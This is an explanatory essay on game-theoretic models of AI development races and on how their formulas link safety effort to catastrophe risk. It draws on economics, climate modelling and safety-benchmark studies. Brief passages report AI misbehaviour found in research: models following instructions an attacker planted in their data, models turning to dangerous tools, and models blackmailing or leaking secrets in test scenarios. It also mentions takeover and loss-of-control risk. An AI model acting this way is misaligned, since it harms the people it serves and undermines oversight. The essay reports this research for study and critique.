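# Catastrophe risk as a known function of safety effort in models of AI races

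## What does a race model assume when it writes safety as one number?

A race model is a mathematical model in which several developers or states compete to be the first to build a powerful AI. The winner gets a large prize, but a carelessly built AI may cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the losers. Each competitor therefore has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Most race models represent this decision as the choice of a single quantity, called safety effort. They convert it into a probability of catastrophe using a formula, the risk function, that all the players know.

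Race models use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The modeller names the players, lists the choices open to each, and gives each player a payoff for every outcome, which is a number for how much that player values it. Where chance also plays a part, players go by the expected payoff, the sum of each payoff times its probability. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both are at the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone, so the game has two equilibria, one at each shop. An equilibrium is stable, but in a race it can be bad for every player.

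### The 2013 model

Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with the first formal treatment of such a race. In its model, each of n teams starts with a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. The team then picks a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

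Suppose a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 meets a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the weaker, less careful team wins. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 40% if the stronger team had won.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is a success. A disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, who reuse the model to study a pledge by AI firms to give away extreme profits, offer e = 0.4 as an example: a rival's victory is then 40% as bad as disaster. (Enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's triumph, is possible, but Armstrong and colleagues leave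 it out.)

The remaining quantity, µ, sets how much capability matters. Skimping on safety almost entirely determines who wins when µ is small, but it seldom changes the winner when µ is large, because teams then differ widely in ability.

### Solving it

Armstrong and colleagues begin with the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They justify this assumption by arguing that AI researchers know their own resources but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will lead to it. Since all the teams are in the same position, one can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n.

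Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay put.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning has an expected payoff of s, and losing to a rival one of (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The team gains εes/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team loses ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss cancel, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

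s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 wherever the formula would give more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

When µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose safety s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the formula gives s = 1, and the risk is zero.

The two bitter rivals would both do better if they agreed to be careful, but each could then gain by being slightly less careful than the other. If both chose s = 1, each would win half the time with no risk of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 at the equilibrium. But if one team then lowered its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 59.5%, and its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. The other team can reason in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues picture the teams reaching the equilibrium gradually,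 each lowering its safety a little as the others lower theirs.

They then solve the race twice more, once with each team knowing its own capability and once with every team knowing everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
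| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

So the zero depends on teams not knowing their own capabilities. A team that knows it is weak expects that it will probably lose if it is careful, so it lowers its safety. With two teams and e = 0.5, a team of capability 0.3 chooses a safety of only 0.2. When all capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must drop to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, the highest safety at which the leader can hold off the challenge. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows the leader a safety of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows total safety.

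Armstrong and colleagues themselves call it surprising that more knowledge means more danger. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, gave a reason to doubt part of this result. In the model, each team chooses its precautions once and keeps them until the AI exists, whereas the leaders of a real laboratory might invest far more in safety once they came to believe that their own work was dangerous. Knowledge of one's own progress could then lower the risk. The one-off choice does seem to explain part of the result in the middle column of the table, but the objection does not address the effect of knowing that a rival is close behind.

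### Total safety at a known price

Armstrong and colleagues define s as the probability that the winner of the race avoids disaster. A team that chooses its safety level therefore chooses this probability directly. The model has no intermediate step in which an amount of effort, such as hours of testing, determines the remaining danger, 1 − s.

It follows that total safety is possible, that any team can choose it by setting s = 1, and that doing so lowers the team's score by a known amount, exactly one unit. Whether one unit is a lot depends on µ, which Bova and colleagues interpret as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. At µ = 1, one unit is the whole distance between the most capable team possible and the least capable. At µ = 2 it is half that distance, and the race between two bitter, ignorant rivals, which had a 50% risk, has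 none. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate µ, but plot the risk against it and remark that the technology largely determines it. The percentages above are therefore illustrations. One can hope that the direction of the effects, such as the rise in risk with enmity, carries over to the world.

Even the zero in the table comes from the definition of s. If the most careful team possible still had a 10% chance of disaster, a winner would succeed with probability 0.9s. Every payoff in the game would shrink by a tenth, so each team's best choice would stay the same. But the two ignorant teams would now face a 10% risk of disaster with enmity 0.5 and a 55% risk with enmity 1. A modeller could not tell from the teams' strategic situation which version is correct.

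Armstrong and colleagues write that they "simply assume that there is a definite probability of an AI-related disaster", which goes up as a team skimps on precautions. In a footnote, they list possible refinements, one of which is to "incorporate uncertainty about the safety levels and the ultimate outcomes", but they say that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". They are a little more guarded in the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), where they say the results point to ways of making AI safer "should these results persist in more realistic models".

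Later models mostly change the formula for catastrophe risk but still treat it as known. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the risk grows with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped precautions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms choose only their speed, and safety advances by itself at a fixed rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed.

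### Four assumptions

Writing safety as one number, as in the 2013 model, involves four assumptions. A modeller can drop any one of them and keep the others.

1. Safety has one dimension. All of a team's precautions add up to a single s, so one can always say which of two developers is the safer. The attraction is tractability, since with one number per player the trade-off against speed has a solution that fits on a line. Roussel and colleagues go further and allow only two values, 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, because they think governments in fact face a choice between pausing and not pausing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a defence of a related shortcut, that of treating catastrophe as something that either happens or does not: for any richer range of good and bad outcomes, some single probability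 leads to the same conclusions. This is a fair point about outcomes. It gives no reason to think that precautions lie on one scale.

2. A developer's safety depends only on its own effort. Nothing that a rival spends or discovers makes a team's own AI any safer, and once the race is over only the winner's precautions count. The reason lies in the premise of the race: if the first AI is powerful enough to settle everything, it no longer matters how careful the losers were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the winner-only part by letting the loser's precautions contribute to overall safety as well, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. In the simplest case (two teams ignorant of their capabilities, µ = 1, e = 1, the best score sure to win) giving the loser's precautions equal weight raises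 the risk from 50% to 75%.

3. Effort buys safety. More precaution always means less risk, and in the 2013 model each further step buys the same reduction as the last. A modeller needs something of this kind to have a dilemma at all, because a team that could not lower the risk by holding back would have no reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues give the everyday grounds for it: checks and staged deployments slow a developer down and reduce the danger. Whether "effort" then means delay or paid research is a further matter, which the symbol s leaves open.

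4. Everyone knows the formula. Game theorists ordinarily assume that the structure of a game is common knowledge, and *Game Theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains why: one can predict an equilibrium only if there is enough information to infer what the players will choose. The derivation above shows the need for it. Each team weighs a gain of εes/µ against a loss of ε/n, and a team that did not know how much risk a small cut in precautions adds could not do the sum. The result is a strange mixture of knowledge and ignorance. In the first version of the race the teams do not know how hard it is to build AI, and yet they know exactly how likely it is to end in disaster at every level of care. Emery-Xu and colleagues do add uncertainty, but in another place. They object to the "strong assumption" that the best performer wins for certain, and put a random contest in its stead, so that a state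 which is behind may win by luck. Both states still know that a winner with safety s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

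## Where do the formulas linking safety effort to catastrophe come from?

Armstrong and colleagues' formula, 1 − s, is true by definition. Other modellers wanted effort to mean something observable in principle, such as money, computing power or skipped safety checks, so they had to choose a formula.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) stays close to the original but divides the race into rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures or skips them to go faster. The probability of a setback is some maximum p times the share of rounds in which the developer skipped safety procedures. If p is 60%, a developer that skips them half the time runs a 30% risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The chance of avoiding disaster is therefore the product of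 each developer's chance of not causing one. If two developers are each 90% safe, that chance is 81%.

Two more formulas come from economists who study growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out what share of its income a society should spend on making AI less dangerous. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examines whether economic growth makes human extinction more or less likely. Neither model includes competing developers, but both treat catastrophe risk as a known function of safety effort, as race models do. They contain some of the most explicit attempts to specify how much safety a unit of effort produces.

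The last three formulas in the table give a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards accumulate over time, so a steady hazard of 1% a year gives a 39% chance of catastrophe over fifty years (1 − e^−0.5).

| Risk function | Where it appears | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − s, for safety s between 0 and 1 | Armstrong and colleagues | Definition and convenience |
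| p × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds) | Han and colleagues | Assumption, for want of data |
| 1 − the product of all developers' chances of avoiding disaster | Jensen and colleagues | Assumption, with slight support from safety benchmarks |
| (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx), for spending x per person | Jones | Expert opinion, loosely, for δ0; assumption for φ and α; convenience for the shape |
| Hazard rate δ·C^ε·H^−β, for consumption C and safety output H | Aschenbrenner | Broad historical trends for the exponents; convenience for the shape |
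| Hazard rate of zero while AI capability is below a rising safety threshold; above it, a possible jump and then a rise with distance | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Assumption |
| Hazard rate (danger from present capability + danger from present progress) × e^−S, for accumulated safety knowledge S | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | A forecasting group's judgements, assumptions, and parameters fitted to them |

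### Jones's exponential

Jones imagines one person who stands for a whole society. This person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the danger from AI and consumes the rest. After a period of T years the danger either strikes, once, or passes for good. The probability that it strikes is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx).

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ0, remains however much people spend. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

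It is hard to judge α directly, so Jones calibrates it using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year) on the problem. The baseline values are δ0 = 1%, φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5 and T = 10 years. With these values, half a percentage point of risk cannot be removed, and each full year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the other half point.

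On the other side of the scales is the value of staying alive. US government agencies value an average American life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, which is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if the person consumed it:

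u′(c) = −δ′(x)·βV,

where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption now, V the value of life after the danger has passed, and β a discount for its lying in the future.

With the baseline values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years' worth of GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk, so total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. If δ0 is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. For comparison, the US lost nearly 4% of GDP by restricting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

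The best share also varies considerably with the other parameters. It is 20.8% if spending can remove four fifths of the risk, 5.9% if it can remove only a fifth, and zero if it can remove only a tenth. The share falls to 7.2% if spending is less effective (ξ = 0.2). It also falls, to 12.5%, if spending is more effective (ξ = 0.8), because reducing the risk then takes less money.

### Where the numbers come from

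The value of life is the firmest of these inputs, because governments already use it. For δ0, Jones appeals to expert opinion. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median respondent put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question, and the means were above 10%. The baseline of 1% is deliberately conservative, well below these figures. The choice matters, because using the survey's lower median of 5% in the same equation, with everything else unchanged, gives a best share of GDP of about a third.

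A more basic problem with using a survey this way is that even a perfectly accurate one gives only one point on the curve, and probably not the one the formula needs. Respondents were presumably estimating the risk in the world they expect, where developers do at least some safety work, but δ0 is the risk when they do none. A single estimate of the risk also doesn't show how much it would fall if spending on safety doubled.

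That information has to come from φ and ξ, and Jones has no survey for either. The baseline for each is 0.5, the middle of a range that runs from 0 to 1 for φ and from 0 to 0.99 for ξ. This is a fair way to represent having no idea. The exponential is also an assumption. Safety spending plausibly has diminishing returns, because people would presumably try the cheapest and most promising measures first. But an exponential assumes much more than that, because it requires each additional year's worth of GDP to remove exactly the same fraction of the remaining danger.

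Other modellers are in a similar position, and several admit it. Han and colleagues say that they use a theoretical model because data on the AI race are not easily available. They mention the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people have developed and adopted it. Yet their policy conclusions depend heavily on p, the risk from always skipping precautions. In a short race where careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, everyone is better off if everyone is careless when p is below 33%, and regulation does harm. When p is above 78%, developers who copy whoever is doing best end up careful without any regulation. There is a dilemma for a regulator to solve only when p is between those two figures. Someone who knew only that p is "substantial" would not know whether to regulate.

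(The straight line in their formula does less work than p. Their developers are always careful, always careless, or careful at first and then imitators of the other side, so hardly anyone ends up in the middle of the line.)

Jensen and colleagues have a little evidence for their assumption that safety grows as a power of the computing resources a developer devotes to it. They cite work in which results on some AI safety benchmarks improved in this way, but note that far less research exists on safety than on performance. The cited work does not connect benchmark scores to the probability of a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A table there marks each input as a scenario target, an assumption or a fitted value, and the accompanying text describes the numbers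 as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk.

### Three curves with the same ends

Suppose a single developer bears the whole cost of a disaster, which is 100. Effort s runs from 0 to 1, and full effort costs 10. With no effort the risk is 20%, and with full effort it is practically zero. The developer wants to minimise the cost of effort plus the expected cost of disaster.

- If the risk falls in a straight line, 0.2(1 − s), the total cost is 20(1 − s) + 10s = 20 − 10s. Every bit of effort saves twice what it costs, so the best effort is 1.
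- If the risk is 0.2·exp(−5s), the total is 20·exp(−5s) + 10s. This is lowest where 100·exp(−5s) = 10, at s = 0.46. Beyond that point almost no risk remains to remove.
- If the risk stays at 20% until effort reaches 0.8 and then vanishes, anything short of 0.8 is money wasted and so is anything more. The best effort is 0.8.

A developer who picks the best effort for one curve may do badly if another is the true one:

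| Effort chosen | Total cost, straight line | Total cost, exponential | Total cost, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.46 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 24.6 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.1 | 10 |

The worst entry is for a developer who assumes the exponential formula when the true one is a threshold. This developer makes nearly half of full effort, gets no benefit from it, and would have done better to make none.

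The effect of a higher cost on the best level of effort also depends on the curve. If full effort cost 21 instead of 10, the best effort on the straight line would fall from 1 to 0, because each unit of effort would cost slightly more than it saved. It would fall from 0.46 to 0.31 on the exponential curve and stay at 0.8 on the threshold curve.

The curves agree at both ends and differ in the middle, so better information about the ends would not help choose between them. At half effort, the risk is 10% on the straight line, 1.6% on the exponential and 20% with the threshold. To tell the curves apart from data, one would have to observe many developers building powerful AI with intermediate safety effort and count the catastrophes, and no such data exist.

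The choice of formula also affects Jones's calculation. If one year's worth of GDP still removes half of the removable risk, but the risk falls in a straight line instead of exponentially, a second year's worth removes the rest. The best share of GDP to spend is then 20% at the baseline risk, not far from the original 15.8%. But when δ0 is halved to 0.5%, the best share is 19%, compared with 8.3% under the exponential. Both curves pass through the point that Jones uses for calibration, so the finding that society should spend about half as much when the risk is half as large depends partly on assuming an exponential.

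### Exponents for the whole economy

Aschenbrenner's hazard rate, δ·C^ε·H^−β, covers existential catastrophes of every kind, including those from AI. C is the world's total consumption, and H is its total output of safety goods, from pollution control to laboratory protection. A 1% increase in consumption raises the hazard by about ε per cent, and a 1% increase in safety output lowers it by about β per cent. Doubling both multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β).

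Much therefore depends on which exponent is larger. An economy that always devotes the same share of its resources to safety becomes safer as it grows if β is larger, and more dangerous if ε is larger. In the second case, it has to keep moving people into safety work to survive. If ε exceeds β by enough, catastrophe comes eventually even with nearly everyone working on safety. The gap required depends on the returns to research, for which Aschenbrenner cites a range of estimates. At the low end of that range, with β = 0.3, humanity has a chance of surviving if ε is 0.4 and none if ε is 0.5.

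A difference of that size should have excellent evidence behind it before anyone relies on it. Aschenbrenner looked for good data on safety spending and found none. The argument that ε is larger rests instead on broad trends. Over the past century, output grew manyfold and dangers such as nuclear winter appeared, even though the share of resources going to safety seems, if anything, to have risen. A simulation then uses values of 0.4 and 0.3 and a hazard of 0.1% a year, a common benchmark in the literature. Aschenbrenner says this is "not meant to be a formal calibration in any sense".

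Even if the exponents described the past correctly, they might change. A mature and well-behaved AI could make possible much better safety technologies than today's, in which case someone who measured ε and β now and trusted the formula would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. Society might also choose to shift its consumption towards less dangerous goods, which would amount to lowering ε. The real course of the danger presumably depends on things that no pair of exponents can capture, such as which technologies arrive first, how dangerous each is and whether important institutions keep working. The importance of ε relative to β may simply result from how the formula is written.

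Some of the model's lessons do not depend on the formula. For example, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more in comparison, so they become willing to pay more for safety. This result seems likely to hold under many risk functions.

The later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), uses a different formula. The hazard is δ·A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of its potential consumption that society allows itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it on a function that the economist Nancy Stokey used for environmental damage, and they give a reason for each restriction. They make α positive because technology appears to have raised the danger historically. They make β greater than 1 so that safety efforts have diminishing returns, and they point to some estimates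 of the cost-effectiveness of reducing existential risk. They make β greater than α because otherwise catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and faster or slower growth could make no difference to survival. That is a good reason to study the case where β is greater than α, but it isn't evidence that this case describes the real world.

They also derive some results without choosing a formula. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, then moving through the levels faster cannot raise the total risk, whatever the shape of the curve relating the two, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. This result may not hold if the hazard also depends on the pace.

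### The precedent in climate economics

Climate economists had a similar argument some years earlier about models that combine climate science with economics to estimate the harm from each additional ton of carbon dioxide. Such a model needs a damage function, which turns a rise in temperature into a loss of output. In a well-known model by William Nordhaus, warming of T degrees reduces output to 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²) of what it would otherwise be.

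Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, writes that this function "is made up out of thin air". Economists have data on the effects of weather, but these cover short periods and small fluctuations, so they cannot show what decades at five degrees warmer would do. Pindyck asks what happens if someone suspects that damage rises faster than the formula allows and replaces the square with a cube. As an invented example, suppose we drop the π₁ term and choose π₂ so that two degrees of warming reduces output by 2% under either version. Six degrees then reduces output by about 16% with the square and 36% with the cube, even though both versions fit the data from mild warming equally well.

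Modellers are free to choose much more than the damage function. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, compares Nordhaus's work, which implied a cost of around $20 or less per ton of carbon dioxide, with a review by Nicholas Stern that implied more than $200. The gap came from different inputs, including the rate at which each discounted the future, and either economist would have come close to the other's estimate by using the other's inputs.

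People who model AI catastrophe are, if anything, in a worse position than climate economists, who can at least observe a little warming and use physics to link carbon to temperature. No comparable theory connects a developer's safety budget to the probability of disaster.

Jones handles unknown parameters by giving each a range of values and running the model many times. Pindyck thinks this method achieves nothing when the equation itself is arbitrary, because nobody knows the right probabilities for the parameters either. In earlier work, he took three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and spread, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to prevent it.

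Defenders of such models can reasonably reply that governments without a model will ask experts, who have models of their own in their heads, and that it is better to have the assumptions on paper, where others can inspect them. Pindyck, who raises this argument himself, agrees that it would hold if modellers were candid about how little they knew. But he says a large computer model often lends "a veneer of scientific legitimacy" to what is really its maker's opinion. He would rather rely on expert opinion openly, perhaps with the help of simple and transparent models.

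This criticism has less force against most race models because they are simple and transparent. Readers can easily see that a formula such as 1 − s is an assumption rather than a finding about AI. The criticism has more force when a model produces a figure that a government might act on, such as a share of GDP, although Jones shows how the share changes with each parameter.

Having the formula on paper also allows anyone to replace it. Take the two bitter rivals in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who are ignorant of their capabilities (µ = 1, e = 1) and face a 50% risk of disaster. Write p(s) for the chance that a winner with safety s succeeds. A team that lowers its safety by ε now gains ε·e·p(s)/µ and loses ε·p′(s)/n, so the equilibrium is where

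p(s)/p′(s) = µ/(en).

When p(s) = s, this gives the old result. If the risk is exp(−5s) instead of 1 − s, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, half as much as before, but the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 29%. If disaster is certain below a safety level of 0.8 and impossible at or above it, both teams choose 0.8 and the risk is zero, because neither can gain by winning with an AI that is certain to cause disaster.

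The 50% was therefore a result of the straight line. The claim that more enmity and more teams mean more danger is more general. At this equilibrium, it holds for any smooth curve on which effort has constant or diminishing returns, because p(s)/p′(s) then rises with s, and a larger e or n lowers s. The claim fails with the threshold, where the rivals are just as safe at any level of enmity.

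## Can one number stand for how safe a developer is?

The three curves in the last section had different shapes, but each made risk depend on a single quantity, s. A real developer does many things for safety, such as training its models to refuse dangerous requests, protecting model files from theft, testing for deception and delaying releases. A modeller who uses s assumes that one number can represent all of these measures.

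A developer's chance of avoiding disaster can easily serve as a single number for its safety, and the 2013 model calls this chance s. But developers pay for safety activities, so the model needs a rule for calculating the chance from those activities.

### The same budget, spent differently

Adding up is easy if all the activities reduce the same danger and trade off at stable rates. Suppose an hour of monitoring always does as much good as two hours of testing. Ten hours of monitoring and twenty of testing are then worth twenty hours of monitoring, and the risk depends only on that total. In general, if x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two activities, there are fixed weights for which

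s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Even so, nobody could work out s from a developer's accounts. If an hour of either activity costs the same, a developer that buys only testing gets half as much safety for its money as one that buys only monitoring. Spending is a good measure of safety only if developers also get the lowest risk they can for what they spend.

These conditions fail easily once there are two dangers. Suppose an AI could cause a catastrophe either because someone misuses it to make a weapon or because its developer loses control of it. Each danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer does nothing, and the two are independent. Each unit of money spent on one danger halves that chance and doesn't affect the other. Developers A, B and C each have four units to spend.

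| Developer | Spent on misuse | Spent on loss of control | Misuse risk | Loss-of-control risk | Risk of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.6% | 10% | 10.6% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 10% | 0.6% | 10.6% |

A is more than twice as dangerous as B on the same budget, but a treaty that required every developer to spend four units would treat them alike. No fixed weights on the two kinds of spending can solve this, because their relative value depends on what a developer has already done. For A, one more unit spent on loss of control reduces risk by about 5 percentage points, while one more spent on misuse reduces it by about 0.3. For B, a unit spent on either reduces risk by the same amount.

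If every developer split its money as B does, the budget alone would determine the risk, and a modeller could go back to using one number. Efficient choice can therefore make up for unstable rates, provided that everyone agrees on how bad the two catastrophes are. (If misuse would kill thousands and loss of control would kill everyone, an even split is no longer the best one.)

Even the total risk is not enough to predict how much a policy would reduce it. A and C both start at 10.6%. Suppose governments restrict the sale of laboratory materials, and this cuts the misuse risk by nine tenths whatever the developer does. A's total risk falls only to 10.1%, while C's falls to 1.6%.

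### When a safety budget makes sense

Much therefore depends on whether developers choose efficiently. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, a group that works on the risks of misaligned AI, takes up this question. In its model, a developer can make an AI deployment safer by making it less useful, but will give up only so much usefulness. Someone who wants more safety can improve safety techniques, to gain more safety for each unit of usefulness lost, or increase the "safety budget", which is how much usefulness the developer will give up.

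The idea fits what Redwood Research calls a rushed reasonable developer, which shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under pressure, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Such a developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the time and resources they take. The teams in the 2013 race model are somewhat similar, since they know the danger and how much speed they must give up to reduce it, although they also want to win for their own sake. Oddly, helping a reasonable developer become more capable can make it safer, because it then has room to give up more speed.

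The idea also fits some developers that care much less about the danger. Suppose valuable employees threaten to quit, and the company offers them concessions up to some total cost. If the employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones they think reduce risk the most, so a bigger budget will mean less risk by their estimate.

A single number stops working when the pressure for safety comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to quiet internal critics will look for whatever appeases them at the least cost. One that has to satisfy outside risk assessors will work on the parts of safety that the assessors can defend to their own audience. Legislators have to specify the required measures in advance and will tend to prefer ones that an outsider can verify. In all these cases, how much a measure affects the danger is only loosely related to whether the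 company adopts it.

In the example above, suppose that A spends its whole budget on misuse because its critics can inspect only its misuse filters. If the critics get that budget doubled to eight units, A's total risk falls from 10.6% to 10.0%, whereas B reached 4.9% with four units.

A legal limit on the total risk would avoid the problem by leaving the choice of measures to the developer. Redwood Research thinks such a limit is unlikely to work. It expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. A regulator who believed that figure would think it insane, so Redwood concludes that a company that passes its risk assessment will probably have passed an inaccurate one. These are one group's judgements, and the post has no data on how developers choose. Redwood expects both kinds of situation to arise, and thinks the kind with outside pressure is plausibly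 more important.

Even in the favourable case, a larger safety budget is not always better. One of the definitions in the post makes safety the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness the chance that nobody else causes one. A reasonable developer already gives the two equal weight. A delay that removed another percentage point of its own risk but added two points of risk from a reckless rival would make the world worse off. Raising the safety budget therefore makes sense only if the developer is spending too little by this standard to begin with.

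### What is left after performance

Treating safety and usefulness as a trade-off assumes that one can tell them apart. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on race models, thinks this is generally hard. If customers will not buy an unsafe product, safety helps a developer win, and competition encourages it. Dafoe suggests that "safety" in these models is best read as a residual, meaning the precautions that remain after accounting for performance. These precautions do not help a developer compete, so a race leads it to neglect them.

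If an AI agent deletes its customers' files, its developer will want to fix it no matter how fierce the race is, because the agent is a bad product. But a precaution that stops one customer in a million from making a pathogen wins very little business. On Dafoe's reading, s includes the precaution against pathogens but not the fix for deleted files.

Counting only the residual effort as s preserves the trade-off with speed, because any precaution that pays for itself is already counted in the capability c. But it changes what the other numbers mean. In the 2013 model, a winner with s = 0 is certain to cause a disaster. Yet a developer that made no residual effort would still do whatever its customers demanded, and some of that would presumably reduce the chance of catastrophe. The value of s also depends on the market. If insurers began to charge more for AI that criminals could easily misuse,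 some of the work against misuse would count as performance, and s would fall even though the developer had done nothing differently.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers can look in data for a part of safety that performance doesn't capture. They have written many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks, that are supposed to measure safety. If the scores simply rise with a model's general ability, they add little information beyond its performance.

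Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known check of this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each model a capability score, the weighted combination of twelve ability tests that varied most between models. Among 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. The correlations were 79% for MT-Bench and 62% for Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well a model's answers match human preferences. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the rise in its "alignment" score as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

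Those two benchmarks are easy to criticize because people like clever answers. We also can't tell from a correlation across models why two scores rise together, since the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety work. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

Later work has found that the link between safety and general ability depends heavily on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents turn to dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models but had one of the worst safety scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored much better at a similar level of ability.

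*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that two scores from the same benchmark can differ in how closely they track general knowledge. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Average accuracy on the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

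So at least some benchmarks measure something besides capability, and what they measure may vary from one benchmark to another. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 through three safety benchmarks for agents, and the rankings differed. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at declining harmful tasks, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but second worst at resisting instructions that an attacker had planted in its data, scoring 0.32. It also judged only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge to be safe. GPT-4.1-nano was the best at resisting planted instructions, scoring 0.94, but scored 0.42 at declining harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues expected the rankings to differ because the benchmarks test different behaviours, but they argue that a buyer who used one score in place of another could choose a different model.

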